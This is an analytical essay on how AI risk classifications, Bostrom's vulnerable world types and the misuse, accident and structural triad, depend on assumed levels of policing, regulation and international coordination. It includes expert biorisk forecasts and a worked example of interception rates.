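# Governance baselines assumed by AI risk classifications

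## Two ways of classifying technological risk, and what a governance baseline is

A classification of technological risk sorts the harms a technology might cause into kinds, usually to help people decide who should do what about each. Anyone who draws one up has some picture of how well institutions work, such as whether the police would notice a plot, whether a regulator can make a company test its product, and whether rival states can keep to an agreement. The governance baseline of a classification, or of a numerical estimate of risk, is the level of policing, regulation and international coordination that it assumes. Some authors state this baseline, while others leave readers to infer it.

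A person with some training in biology might use an AI system to prepare an attack with a pathogen. If the AI company could have stopped him by noticing his requests, the firm that sold him synthetic DNA by checking the order, or the police by acting on a report from either, "misuse" seems the right name. After the attack, people would ask about him and about whichever check failed. If nobody could have stopped him, because the model ran on his own computer, the materials were on sale everywhere and no police force watches people that closely, "misuse" is still accurate but leaves out the larger problem. A whole civilization is exposed to anyone with his motives, and somebody else probably would have carried out an attack if he had not. If the AI company could have stopped him but had dropped its checks because competitors without them were taking its customers, many people would call that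 a structural problem.

Police do sometimes stop people in time. In October 2026 they arrested a man in Sydney after Interpol flagged conversations in which he allegedly told the chatbot Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre, according to The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans with AI chatbot*. His lawyer called the words a stress-induced outburst. But The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. These cases are too few to estimate a rate of interception, especially for pathogens.

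### The urn and the triad

Describing the attack as the exposure of a civilization is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's approach in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put balls back, so a civilization that keeps drawing is simply hoping that none of them is black.

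The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and diverse motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

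- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves (the "apocalyptic residual") make devastation extremely likely. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whoever struck first came away almost unharmed.
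- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as it might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, so that people devastate civilization inadvertently when they discover it. His cleanest case is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting the planet into strange matter, an exotic form of matter.

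Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers the types as tools for thinking about what would devastate civilization and what could prevent it. He sets the threshold for devastation short of extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, such as far more surveillance or something like a world government. A technology that kills a few thousand people a year falls outside his types, however badly governments handle it.

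In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that people in AI policy tended to divide risks into misuse and accidents, which they thought missed a great deal. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when somebody makes a deepfake (realistic synthetic video or audio) to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. They argue that both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm.

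They add a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes the incentives and environments in which people make decisions, and how these shape AI in turn. Their leading example is nuclear deterrence. If AI became good enough at finding missiles and submarines, a state could no longer be sure its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. In a crisis, that state would be under pressure to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even though nobody misused it, it worked as intended, and the fighting need not involve it at all.

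Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what AI policy overlooks, so they recommend bringing in social scientists and historians and spending more time on shared norms and institutions. They set no minimum level of harm, and their article includes nuclear war, privacy erosion and monopolistic markets.

Bostrom classifies technologies (strictly, levels of technology) by how they would devastate a civilization, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify the causes of harm, with attention to what a policymaker could change. The pathogen attack can therefore be both a case of misuse and a symptom of a Type-1 vulnerability. The nuclear example of structural risk is also nearly the same as Bostrom's illustration of Type-2a.

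### Four kinds of baseline

People mean at least four different things when they describe a risk "by default".

The simplest baseline is current governance, held fixed while the technology changes. Bostrom's default condition is one example. He describes the present world order, including its treaties and police forces, and asks what happens when it meets a technology it cannot handle. Another is the "business-as-usual" scenario of Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in which organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigation. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about harms over the following five years. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

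A baseline can also project current policy forward. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations' panel on climate change, describes baseline scenarios as ones with no mitigation beyond policies already in force, legislated or planned. For example, if a parliament has passed a law that will require DNA suppliers to check their customers from next year, the IPCC's rule includes that law in the baseline, and an attacker has to get past the checks. A baseline that holds governance exactly as it is today leaves the law out. The wording of the business-as-usual scenario could fit either approach. The IPCC adds that its baselines are counterfactual constructions, not predictions. This can be true of the other kinds of baseline too, since an analyst may assume that governments do nothing more simply to measure what doing more would achieve.

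Ideal coordination is the most generous baseline. It assumes that everyone whose decision matters can reach an agreement and rely on the others to keep it. This is unrealistic, but it helps in working out why a disaster happened. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the key actors would have gone ahead even if "adequately coordinated", so that the cause was bad luck and not a failure to coordinate. The same test applies to the pathogen attack. If the AI companies would have released the model that helped the attacker even if they had all been able to bind one another, because they honestly underestimated the model, then competition between them does not explain the release.

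Risk managers often go to the opposite extreme and assess risk as if there were no controls. Stanford University's *Definition of Inherent Risk* defines inherent risk as the risk to an entity in the absence of any mitigation by its leadership. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares management controls to a filter, with inherent risk as the water above it and residual risk as the smaller pool below. For the attacker, having no controls would mean that the model refuses nothing, the supplier checks nothing and there are no police.

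Bostrom's condition allows for highly functional states with laws and police, so it differs from this last baseline despite the word "anarchic". He denies only that such states can make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break their laws. The risk managers' version is also less bare than it looks, because it explicitly removes only the entity's own controls. A university working out its inherent risk of fire, for example, presumably still assumes that the city has a fire brigade.

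### Baselines in the definition and in the background

An author can state any of these baselines in a definition or assume it without saying so. A rough test is to remove the words about governance and see whether the definition still covers the same cases. Bostrom's definition of Type-1 includes the phrase "given the semi-anarchic default condition". Without that phrase, the definition does not specify how closely anyone is watching the people with the bombs, so one cannot say whether devastation is likely.

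*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, contains a less conspicuous example. Accidents, on its definition, are harms from unintentional failures that occur even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices". Strike out the part about safety practices and the failures of careless companies come in as well. (It is an odd thing to build into the definition, given that the same work complains that AI development often follows a "move fast and break things" mentality.)

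Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions of misuse and accident don't mention police, regulators or treaties, so they contain no explicit governance baseline that could be removed. If they depend on one, the reader has to infer it from the examples and the remedies given for each category, and two careful readers could well infer different baselines.

Stating a baseline lets other people substitute a different one. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the severity that Saeri and colleagues' experts assigned to them. The main comparison uses the business-as-usual ratings, and a second uses ratings that assume "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" by organizations and governments. Neither shows a clear relationship between acknowledgement and severity, so the result does not seem to depend on the choice of baseline.

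### Probability, remedy and category

A governance counterfactual is a hypothetical change to the baseline, used to work out what would have happened as a result. Such a change might make the risk more or less probable, make a different remedy appropriate, or put the risk in a different category.

The effect on probability is the easiest to see. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize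 influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders.

These figures are opinions about rare events, and the participants badly misjudged timing. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The comparison between scenarios is more useful than the absolute numbers. When the experts held the AI's capability fixed and changed only the safeguards, their estimate fell by about two thirds, from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. In both cases they were estimating the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues' panel kept the same label for the risk from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks but lowered its estimate of the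 chance of catastrophe from 21 to 12 per cent when it assumed pragmatic mitigation.

The appropriate remedy can also change while a risk's classification stays the same. In a country whose DNA suppliers already screen every order, another screening law adds little, and the effort might do more good if it went into the AI models' own safeguards. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which a single malicious use of some biotechnology could cause a pandemic that kills billions. A state that polices its own citizens perfectly is still in danger if another state refuses to police its own. The remedy must then include a way to make the other state comply, but Bostrom still classifies the vulnerability as Type-1.

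A category changes only if some condition in its definition holds under one baseline and fails under another. The definition of accidents in *The AI Risk Spectrum* has such a condition. An unintended failure of a well-meaning company's model counts as an accident if a regulator makes the company follow reasonable safety practices, but not if there is no regulator and the company drops those practices.

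In practice, remedies and categories are harder to separate, because people often define categories with remedies in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (the AI system doing things it knows its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the human or the AI has bad intent, on the grounds that the two call for very different mitigations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also sorts risks by intent and lists matching measures, such as customer checks and stronger security against misuse, or accountability and failure analysis for unintentional harm.

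If a category is largely a set of remedies, it fits a risk somewhat less well under a baseline where none of them works, even if the risk still meets the category's definition. For example, an AI company's customer checks don't apply to an attacker who runs a model on his own computer. One could object that what a thing is doesn't depend on what anyone can do about it, since a murder in a town without police is still a murder. The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of the classification, and it may matter less to someone allocating a safety budget than to someone assigning blame.

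It can be unclear how to classify a risk for reasons unrelated to governance. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI helping to synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs both in their weapons and cyberattacks category, which requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and in their dangerous capabilities category, where the harm could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. Better policing might prevent the attack, but the choice of category would still be unclear.

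## The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom describes the default condition as a world order with three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack means of real-time surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group in their territory to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
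- Limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems and protects global commons, particularly when the stakes are high and states have vital security interests in the outcome.
- Diverse motivations. A large population of actors, both individuals and states, has a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act to a substantial degree out of perceived self-interest (money, power, status, comfort, convenience). Some, the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

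The first two features make up the governance baseline. The third describes the people and states that institutions have to deal with, and it has probably been true of every large society.

Even a country with very little crime falls short of the standard for policing, because a determined person there could probably kill somebody before anyone stopped him. The standard depends on what a state is able to do, not on what it does from day to day. Bostrom thinks that if states built a system for watching everyone, civilization would have left the default condition as far as policing goes, even if the system stayed mostly switched off.

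### Anarchy among individuals as well as states

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom explains in a note that he instead treats anarchy as a matter of degree, tries to stay fairly neutral between that field's schools of thought, and includes a lack of governance "at the bottom" as well as at the top. He gives the example of rape and murder, which many states try to prevent but people still commit.

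Two well-run neighbouring countries with no world government above them are in anarchy in the traditional sense, however good their police forces are. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition also depends on policing. Each country tolerates a few murders a year because a murderer usually kills one or two people. If a murderer could destroy a city, the same rate of police failure would be a disaster, even though the institutions had got no worse.

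Anarchy comes in degrees, so there is no single point at which a civilization leaves it. The hypothesis requires only that civilization "sufficiently" exits the default condition, and how far is sufficient depends on the technology. A treaty with good inspections might be enough to control a weapon that has to be built in a factory, but nearly useless for one that can be made in a kitchen.

### Vulnerability as a kind of fragility

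The default condition appears in three of the four definitions of vulnerability, in slightly different places. In Type-1 it qualifies the outcome, in that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely if the condition holds. In Type-2a it qualifies only powerful actors' incentive to devastate civilization, since they are able to do so under any governance. In Type-2b it likewise qualifies the incentive.

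The definition of Type-0 leaves the condition out. Bostrom suggests that one could see Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation takes zero ill-intentioned people. Normally responsible people give the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny, decide to use it, and are wrong. Better police would have nobody to arrest. (Coordination still matters to Type-0, because he adds a test to separate bad luck from coordination failure.)

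Each of the other three types of vulnerability is defined by what would happen under a particular level of governance, much as fragility is defined by what would happen to a glass under ordinary handling. A wine glass packed in a box is still fragile. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home but the police could intercept practically everyone who tried, the world would still have a Type-1 vulnerability, because devastation would be extremely likely in the default condition. Bostrom would call that world "stabilized" with respect to the vulnerability, which is why he says that the hypothesis, even if true, doesn't mean civilization is doomed.

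He also allows for vulnerabilities to close. The vulnerability from easy nuclear bombs would close if later technology made it reasonably affordable to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if people lost the ability to make the bombs and had no large stock of finished ones left. A government could then cut its police budget with little effect, whereas the same cut would bring the danger back at once if policing had only stabilized the vulnerability.

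The Type-1 classification assumes the semi-anarchic default condition. A technology therefore stays Type-1 even if different governance, such as far better policing, could change whether a catastrophe happens. An analyst who used the actual level of governance instead would get a different answer, and would have to reclassify the technology every time a police force improved or declined.

Technology and governance are hard to separate. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs and organizational techniques, so a new method of running weapons inspections could be both a technology and an improvement in governance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) says he once thought that whether "recipes for ruin" exist (simple, cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe) depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology,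 but he came to think this was too simple. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, and fire is much easier to deal with in a place that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws.

An analyst can hold the technology fixed, set policing and coordination at the default level, and ask what would happen. But the definitions leave unclear whether a network of disease-monitoring stations counts as technology or governance, so the analyst has to decide.

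### Which capacity stabilizes which type

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize the world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects only limited protection from the first two. Stopping invention altogether would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives could help when only a few states hold the dangerous capability, since two nuclear powers as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from a first-strike advantage. It would help much less if the capability were widespread.

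A Type-1 vulnerability calls mainly for preventive policing. Deterrence is inadequate because the apocalyptic residual includes people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Keeping the method secret probably fails because somebody else rediscovers it, and restricting materials fails if they are as common as glass, metal and batteries. The police therefore have to catch people while they prepare, which is much easier when preparation takes a long time, is conspicuous, and looks different from legal activity.

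At the extreme, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones (he says the Orwellian name is intentional). Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Type-2a vulnerabilities require global governance because the dangerous actors are mostly states. Even total surveillance of its citizens would not remove a government's own reason to strike first. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on efficient tax collection, conscription and propaganda, though it might also help indirectly, for example by making disarmament treaties easier to verify. He calls the solution "trivial" under effective global governance: every state would be prohibited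 from using the technology destructively and inspected as intrusively as necessary.

Type-2b vulnerabilities usually need global governance too, but much less surveillance than Type-1 vulnerabilities. If the harm is a dangerous build-up of greenhouse gases, a government can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. The hard part is getting enough states to adopt the rules. Changing people's motives would do little here. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their yearly income and devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent could be enough to tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, this would help only if the saving fell between the two figures.

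One exception is a Type-2b scenario of Bostrom's in which a growing mob kills anyone who refuses to join. Each person has a reason to join, and stopping the mob might take far more surveillance and social control than stopping pollution would.

Addressing some vulnerabilities requires both capacities, because individuals do something hard to regulate and their governments have reasons not to regulate it, even if they could. One example is the pathogen that a single person could use to kill billions, if one state refuses to monitor its citizens on grounds of privacy. Even if that state's institutions otherwise work admirably, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

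Neither capacity offers much direct protection against Type-0. More caution by whoever first handles the technology could help, but only if less cautious people did not rush in after them. Preventing that rush might itself require global governance. Type-0 is presumably one reason Bostrom says the two capacities together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities rather than all.

### How good the policing would have to be

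Numbers make the first feature's phrase "virtually impossible" easier to assess. Suppose that one person in a million would attack, that the world has 8 billion people, and that all of them have the means. There are then 8,000 attackers. If each tries once and the police intercept 99 per cent of the attacks, 80 succeed. If they intercept 99.99 per cent, about one does. These figures are illustrative, though Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual.

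Whether 80 successes would devastate civilization depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom sets the threshold at the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.2 billion people. The police would have to do better than the rates below to keep the expected death toll under that threshold.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion | Interception rate at which that many get through |
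|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 85 per cent |
| 10 million | 120 | 98.5 per cent |
| 100 million | 12 | 99.85 per cent |

A world that intercepted 90 per cent of attackers would be under the threshold in the first row, despite 800 million deaths. (The economic collapse that followed would probably meet Bostrom's separate threshold for lost GDP anyway.)

If a single success is fatal, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. When the police stop each of 8,000 attackers independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − *p*^8000. At 99.99 per cent interception, it is about 55 per cent. Keeping it below 1 per cent takes an interception rate of about 99.9999 per cent, or one miss in a million attempts, which gives a chance of about 0.8 per cent. If 8,000 people tried every year, the chance of a success within ten years would be nearly 8 per cent even at this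 interception rate.

The same numbers help to explain Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. Suppose the number is between 1 and 8,000, a range of about 13 doublings, and is equally likely to fall in each. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 then prevents devastation only if the number falls in the last doubling, which has a probability of about 8 per cent. Intercepting 99.99 per cent of attackers is roughly equivalent to halving their number 13 times.

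The example oversimplifies in two important ways. It assumes that everyone has the means to attack, but many of the people with the motive would presumably be incompetent or lack access to the right equipment. Accounting for this could cut the 8,000 to a few hundred or a few dozen. The example also assumes that each attack's chance of being intercepted is independent, which is probably wrong because a method that evades one police force may well evade the others. Failures would then come in clusters, making a high average interception rate less reassuring than it seems.

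It also leaves out people the police stop by mistake. Bostrom thinks the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

### Whether the world could wait until the danger is visible

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to wait. If the danger comes from a technology that nobody has invented, governments could build the necessary institutions once it appears.

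Bostrom doubts that this would work, and his main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and dismantling most of their weapons would have substantially reduced the risk and saved a great deal of money. Yet after several decades of effort, they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom grants that a worse danger might produce more political will, but the technology behind it could also give states stronger reasons to cheat or to stay out of an agreement.

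Even a successful agreement takes time. Governments have to agree to take part, negotiate terms and build an organization to enforce them, and some may change their minds before the reluctant ones join. A policing system capable of monitoring everybody would also take years to build, while a popular blogger might need an afternoon to explain how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom thinks the warning time could be hours or days, or even negative, meaning that the protection has to be in place before the danger is clear to everyone. This could happen if officials cannot explain the threat without revealing the method.

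Bostrom's compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", as he calls it, carries some of the dangers of using it. He also suggests that a careful project begun in a calm period might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic.

The historical evidence is more mixed than the nuclear example alone suggests. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which states successfully dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals. But governments had years of warning about ozone depletion, so the case is better evidence about slow Type-2b harms than about a weapon that suddenly becomes easy for anyone to make. The timing argument seems strongest for Type-1 and is weaker where damage builds up slowly and people can measure it.

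### Objections to the baseline

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards the Type-1 scenario. He had not seen a data series showing that smaller groups are becoming able to do more damage, though many people in technology claim that guns, germs, computer hacking and so on are having this effect. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapons' lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. Heavy weapons also need large support teams.

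This is a good reason to doubt that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. (A commenter under Hanson's post fairly objected that thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal, although they would still need to know how to use them.) The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't depend on such a trend, because it concerns capabilities that people might gain in the future.

Nielsen imagines a planet whose past might give little indication of future dangers. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they understand enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, they can ignite the magnesium. It burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the sands. Nielsen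 has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but if it works, a chart of the damage an individual could do on that planet would be flat until someone ignited the sand.

The example also shows why the hypothesis is so hard to test, since, as Nielsen points out, it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. A catastrophe would show that one of them was dangerous, but not that the catastrophe was nearly inevitable. People's views therefore depend heavily on intuitions from their own fields. Evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, but a long safe history is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

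Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis", a rough converse of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, is that civilization is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default state. So an optimist and a pessimist about technology can use the same governance baseline and disagree only about which technologies are possible. Nielsen finds it somewhat problematic that the baseline's first two features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks, and that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans. The second objection matters little if we are discussing only our own civilization. The first may explain why it is hard to say when a world has left the condition, since there are many ways to supply what it lacks.

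Hanson also thinks the argument is lopsided. Bostrom discusses new reasons to want more governance but says almost nothing about the downsides, because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits in unfamiliar futures should look for unfamiliar downsides too. He worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, and he suspects that existing institutions handle them especially badly, citing the policy world's poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. These are objections to acting on the hypothesis, so the default condition can still serve as a baseline for classification.

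Another objection is that a government strong enough to stop every attacker might be more dangerous than the attackers. A world government would have to stay in power to protect anyone. If it monitored everybody, many people would resist it, and it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that threatened its position. It might keep a nuclear arsenal, which Bostrom allows as a way to stop states from rearming, and it would run AI systems that watched the whole population, so it would hold some of the technologies that people fear most. Governments acting against their own people caused many of the worst mass killings and famines in history.

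A government with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Few states tax carbon, and many subsidize fossil fuels within their own borders, though they could stop without a world government. Bostrom can answer that his second capacity is by definition the ability to solve the gravest coordination problems reliably, so a world government that ignored them would not qualify. This answer protects the claim that effective global governance would stabilize a Type-2a vulnerability, but it leaves open whether anybody could build such governance.

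He concedes much of this, writing that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could be a single point of failure. In note 47 he accepts that either capacity might raise civilization's total vulnerability. For example, global coordination might make effective national policing less likely, or vice versa. Powerful surveillance might also make leaders more prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 risks, though he adds that it might make them less prone. In note 48 he describes regimes that together reach the threshold for devastation by killing their own populations. Today this would usually backfire on a ruler by causing revolts and wrecking the economy. It might not backfire if an AI police force could suppress revolts and robots could do the work, though he thinks those technologies would often weaken the ruler's motive as well.

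Bostrom's defence is that he offers only one consideration in favour of stronger governance, without claiming that it outweighs the others, and that it supports only narrow powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that would be devastating if left unresolved. Nielsen is extremely hesitant about surveillance on this scale but wonders whether people could design a form of it with very strong guarantees of liberty. He is somewhat encouraged that most existing systems were designed and operated with little outside oversight, which leaves obvious improvements to try. Neither he nor Bostrom has worked out a design, and until somebody does, it's hard to know how much weight to give the possibility.

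The classification also has a gap in how it covers the danger from strong states. Bostrom treats the murderous regimes of note 48 as a special case of Type-2a, which by definition concerns incentives that powerful actors face in the default condition. But a regime whose AI police could reliably suppress any resistance would already have largely left that condition within its own borders. A single world government would have left it at the global level too. If that government killed a billion of its own citizens for reasons that arose only from its new position, the catastrophe would not fit any of the four types.

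## What accident, misuse and structural risk assume about institutions

Bostrom includes his governance baseline in his definitions, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave theirs implicit. The best clue to it is their explanation that the accident, misuse and structural perspectives differ in their "implicit policy counterfactuals". When people think about a harm, they usually imagine, often without saying so, a change that would have made it less likely, and they favour policies that would bring about that change.

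Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, the risk falls a lot because a single agent behaves differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent would leave the level of risk "basically" unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide.

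Suppose fifty companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.5 per cent. Making one company perfectly careful lowers this to 99.4 per cent, whereas a rule that cuts every company's chance to 1 per cent lowers it to about 40 per cent. But if only one company could build such a system, making that company perfectly careful would remove the whole risk. Governance partly determines how many companies there are, since a government could license just one.

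These policy counterfactuals concern how people behave. They differ somewhat from governance counterfactuals, which change the level of policing, regulation or coordination. An engineer might become more cautious because a regulator fined her employer, or because she read a book about bridge collapses. The idea that the triad presupposes working institutions comes from an added assumption about who or what would produce the change.

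### The argument from remedies

The argument for that idea goes roughly as follows:

1. The remedies people attach to misuse and accidents are guidelines, limits on access, and punishment.
2. These remedies reduce risk only if somebody enforces them.
3. So the categories of misuse and accident assume enforcement.

The claim about remedies is well supported. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that focusing on the last step before a harm puts the "policy spotlight" on codes of ethics for the people who build and use AI, curbs on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment as a deterrent. But they also mention reviewing AI research before publication. They add that people working on accidents especially emphasise making systems interpretable (so that humans can roughly understand their behaviour) and robust (so that they don't fail catastrophically in new circumstances).

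Technical remedies were part of the accident category early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. Designers can correct that objective whether or not their country has an AI regulator.

Some remedies depend on enforcement more than others. Punishment needs police and courts, and it deters only people who think they might get caught and would mind being punished. Access limits need somebody to control the technology, which could be a company that turns away suspicious customers. Its refusals achieve little if a competitor will serve the same people, and it may take a regulator to get the competitor to refuse them too. Guidelines can work without enforcement when they take little money or effort to follow, and are most likely to fail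 when breaking them is profitable. A company has its own reasons to make technical fixes if it would bear the losses from failures, but those reasons are weaker when the losses would fall on outsiders.

Enforcement may also not be enough. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the organizational dynamics that cause the drift operate through those same processes. An inspector who checked that a company had run all its tests would then find nothing wrong. The argument is by analogy with a pattern found in three technological disasters, but it does count against assuming that a rule works whenever it is enforced.

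The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the categories assume working institutions because the remedies do. Using a deepfake to defraud a pensioner is still misuse in a country whose courts have collapsed. The argument does support a conclusion about how people use the categories. If a government adviser classifies a risk as misuse, recommends longer prison sentences and considers the problem dealt with, she is assuming that the police can find the culprits.

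*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, states this assumption most clearly. It describes institutions such as social norms, laws, police forces and intelligence services as "fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm", despite significant gaps. They make some attacks impossible, for example when police intercept an attacker, and deter others, for example through fear of prison. According to the paper, AI could disrupt this by giving one person weapons expertise and a large workforce, helping them evade surveillance, reducing their need for human accomplices, and developing faster than society's defences adapt.

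In discussing misuse, the paper assumes a baseline of fairly good policing but warns that it may not last. Its definition of misuse doesn't depend on that baseline, because it covers users who intentionally use an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, whether or not there are police.

### Weak regulators and no authority above states

The argument fits the whole triad much less well, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticize weak institutions at some length. They write that legislatures, agencies and courts within a country can change the pressures on companies through regulation and legal liability. In practice, the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

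The problem is harder between countries, because there is no legitimate authority above states to help implement even an ideal set of rules. One example comes from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and this left it at an operational disadvantage. An adversary could reason the same way. Each side might build the weapons despite knowing they were prone to accidents, because neither could rely on the other to hold back.

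They also list what a new international norm would need: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and political means of credibly punishing violators. Even then, they say, success isn't guaranteed. The list suggests that they don't take enforcement for granted. On relations between states, their view is close to Bostrom's "limited capacity for global governance". Domestically, they are concerned with supervising companies, while he is mostly concerned with policing individuals.

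Some of their structural examples even depend on institutions being inadequate. AI might favour big companies through increasing returns to scale, but a capable enough competition authority could prevent at least some of the resulting monopolies. Cheap data collection erodes privacy much further where the law permits it or nobody enforces the law. Nuclear instability is harder to attribute to a poorly funded agency, though reliable arms control would presumably reduce it.

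The assumption that enforcement works belongs mainly to people who treat accidents and misuse as a complete list of AI risks. It is stronger for misuse than for accidents, because many remedies for accidents are technical. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer the structural perspective as a complement to the other two because they want analysts to ask about institutions as well. But they don't specify how weak they think regulators are, so careful readers can infer different governance baselines.

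### The Uber crash

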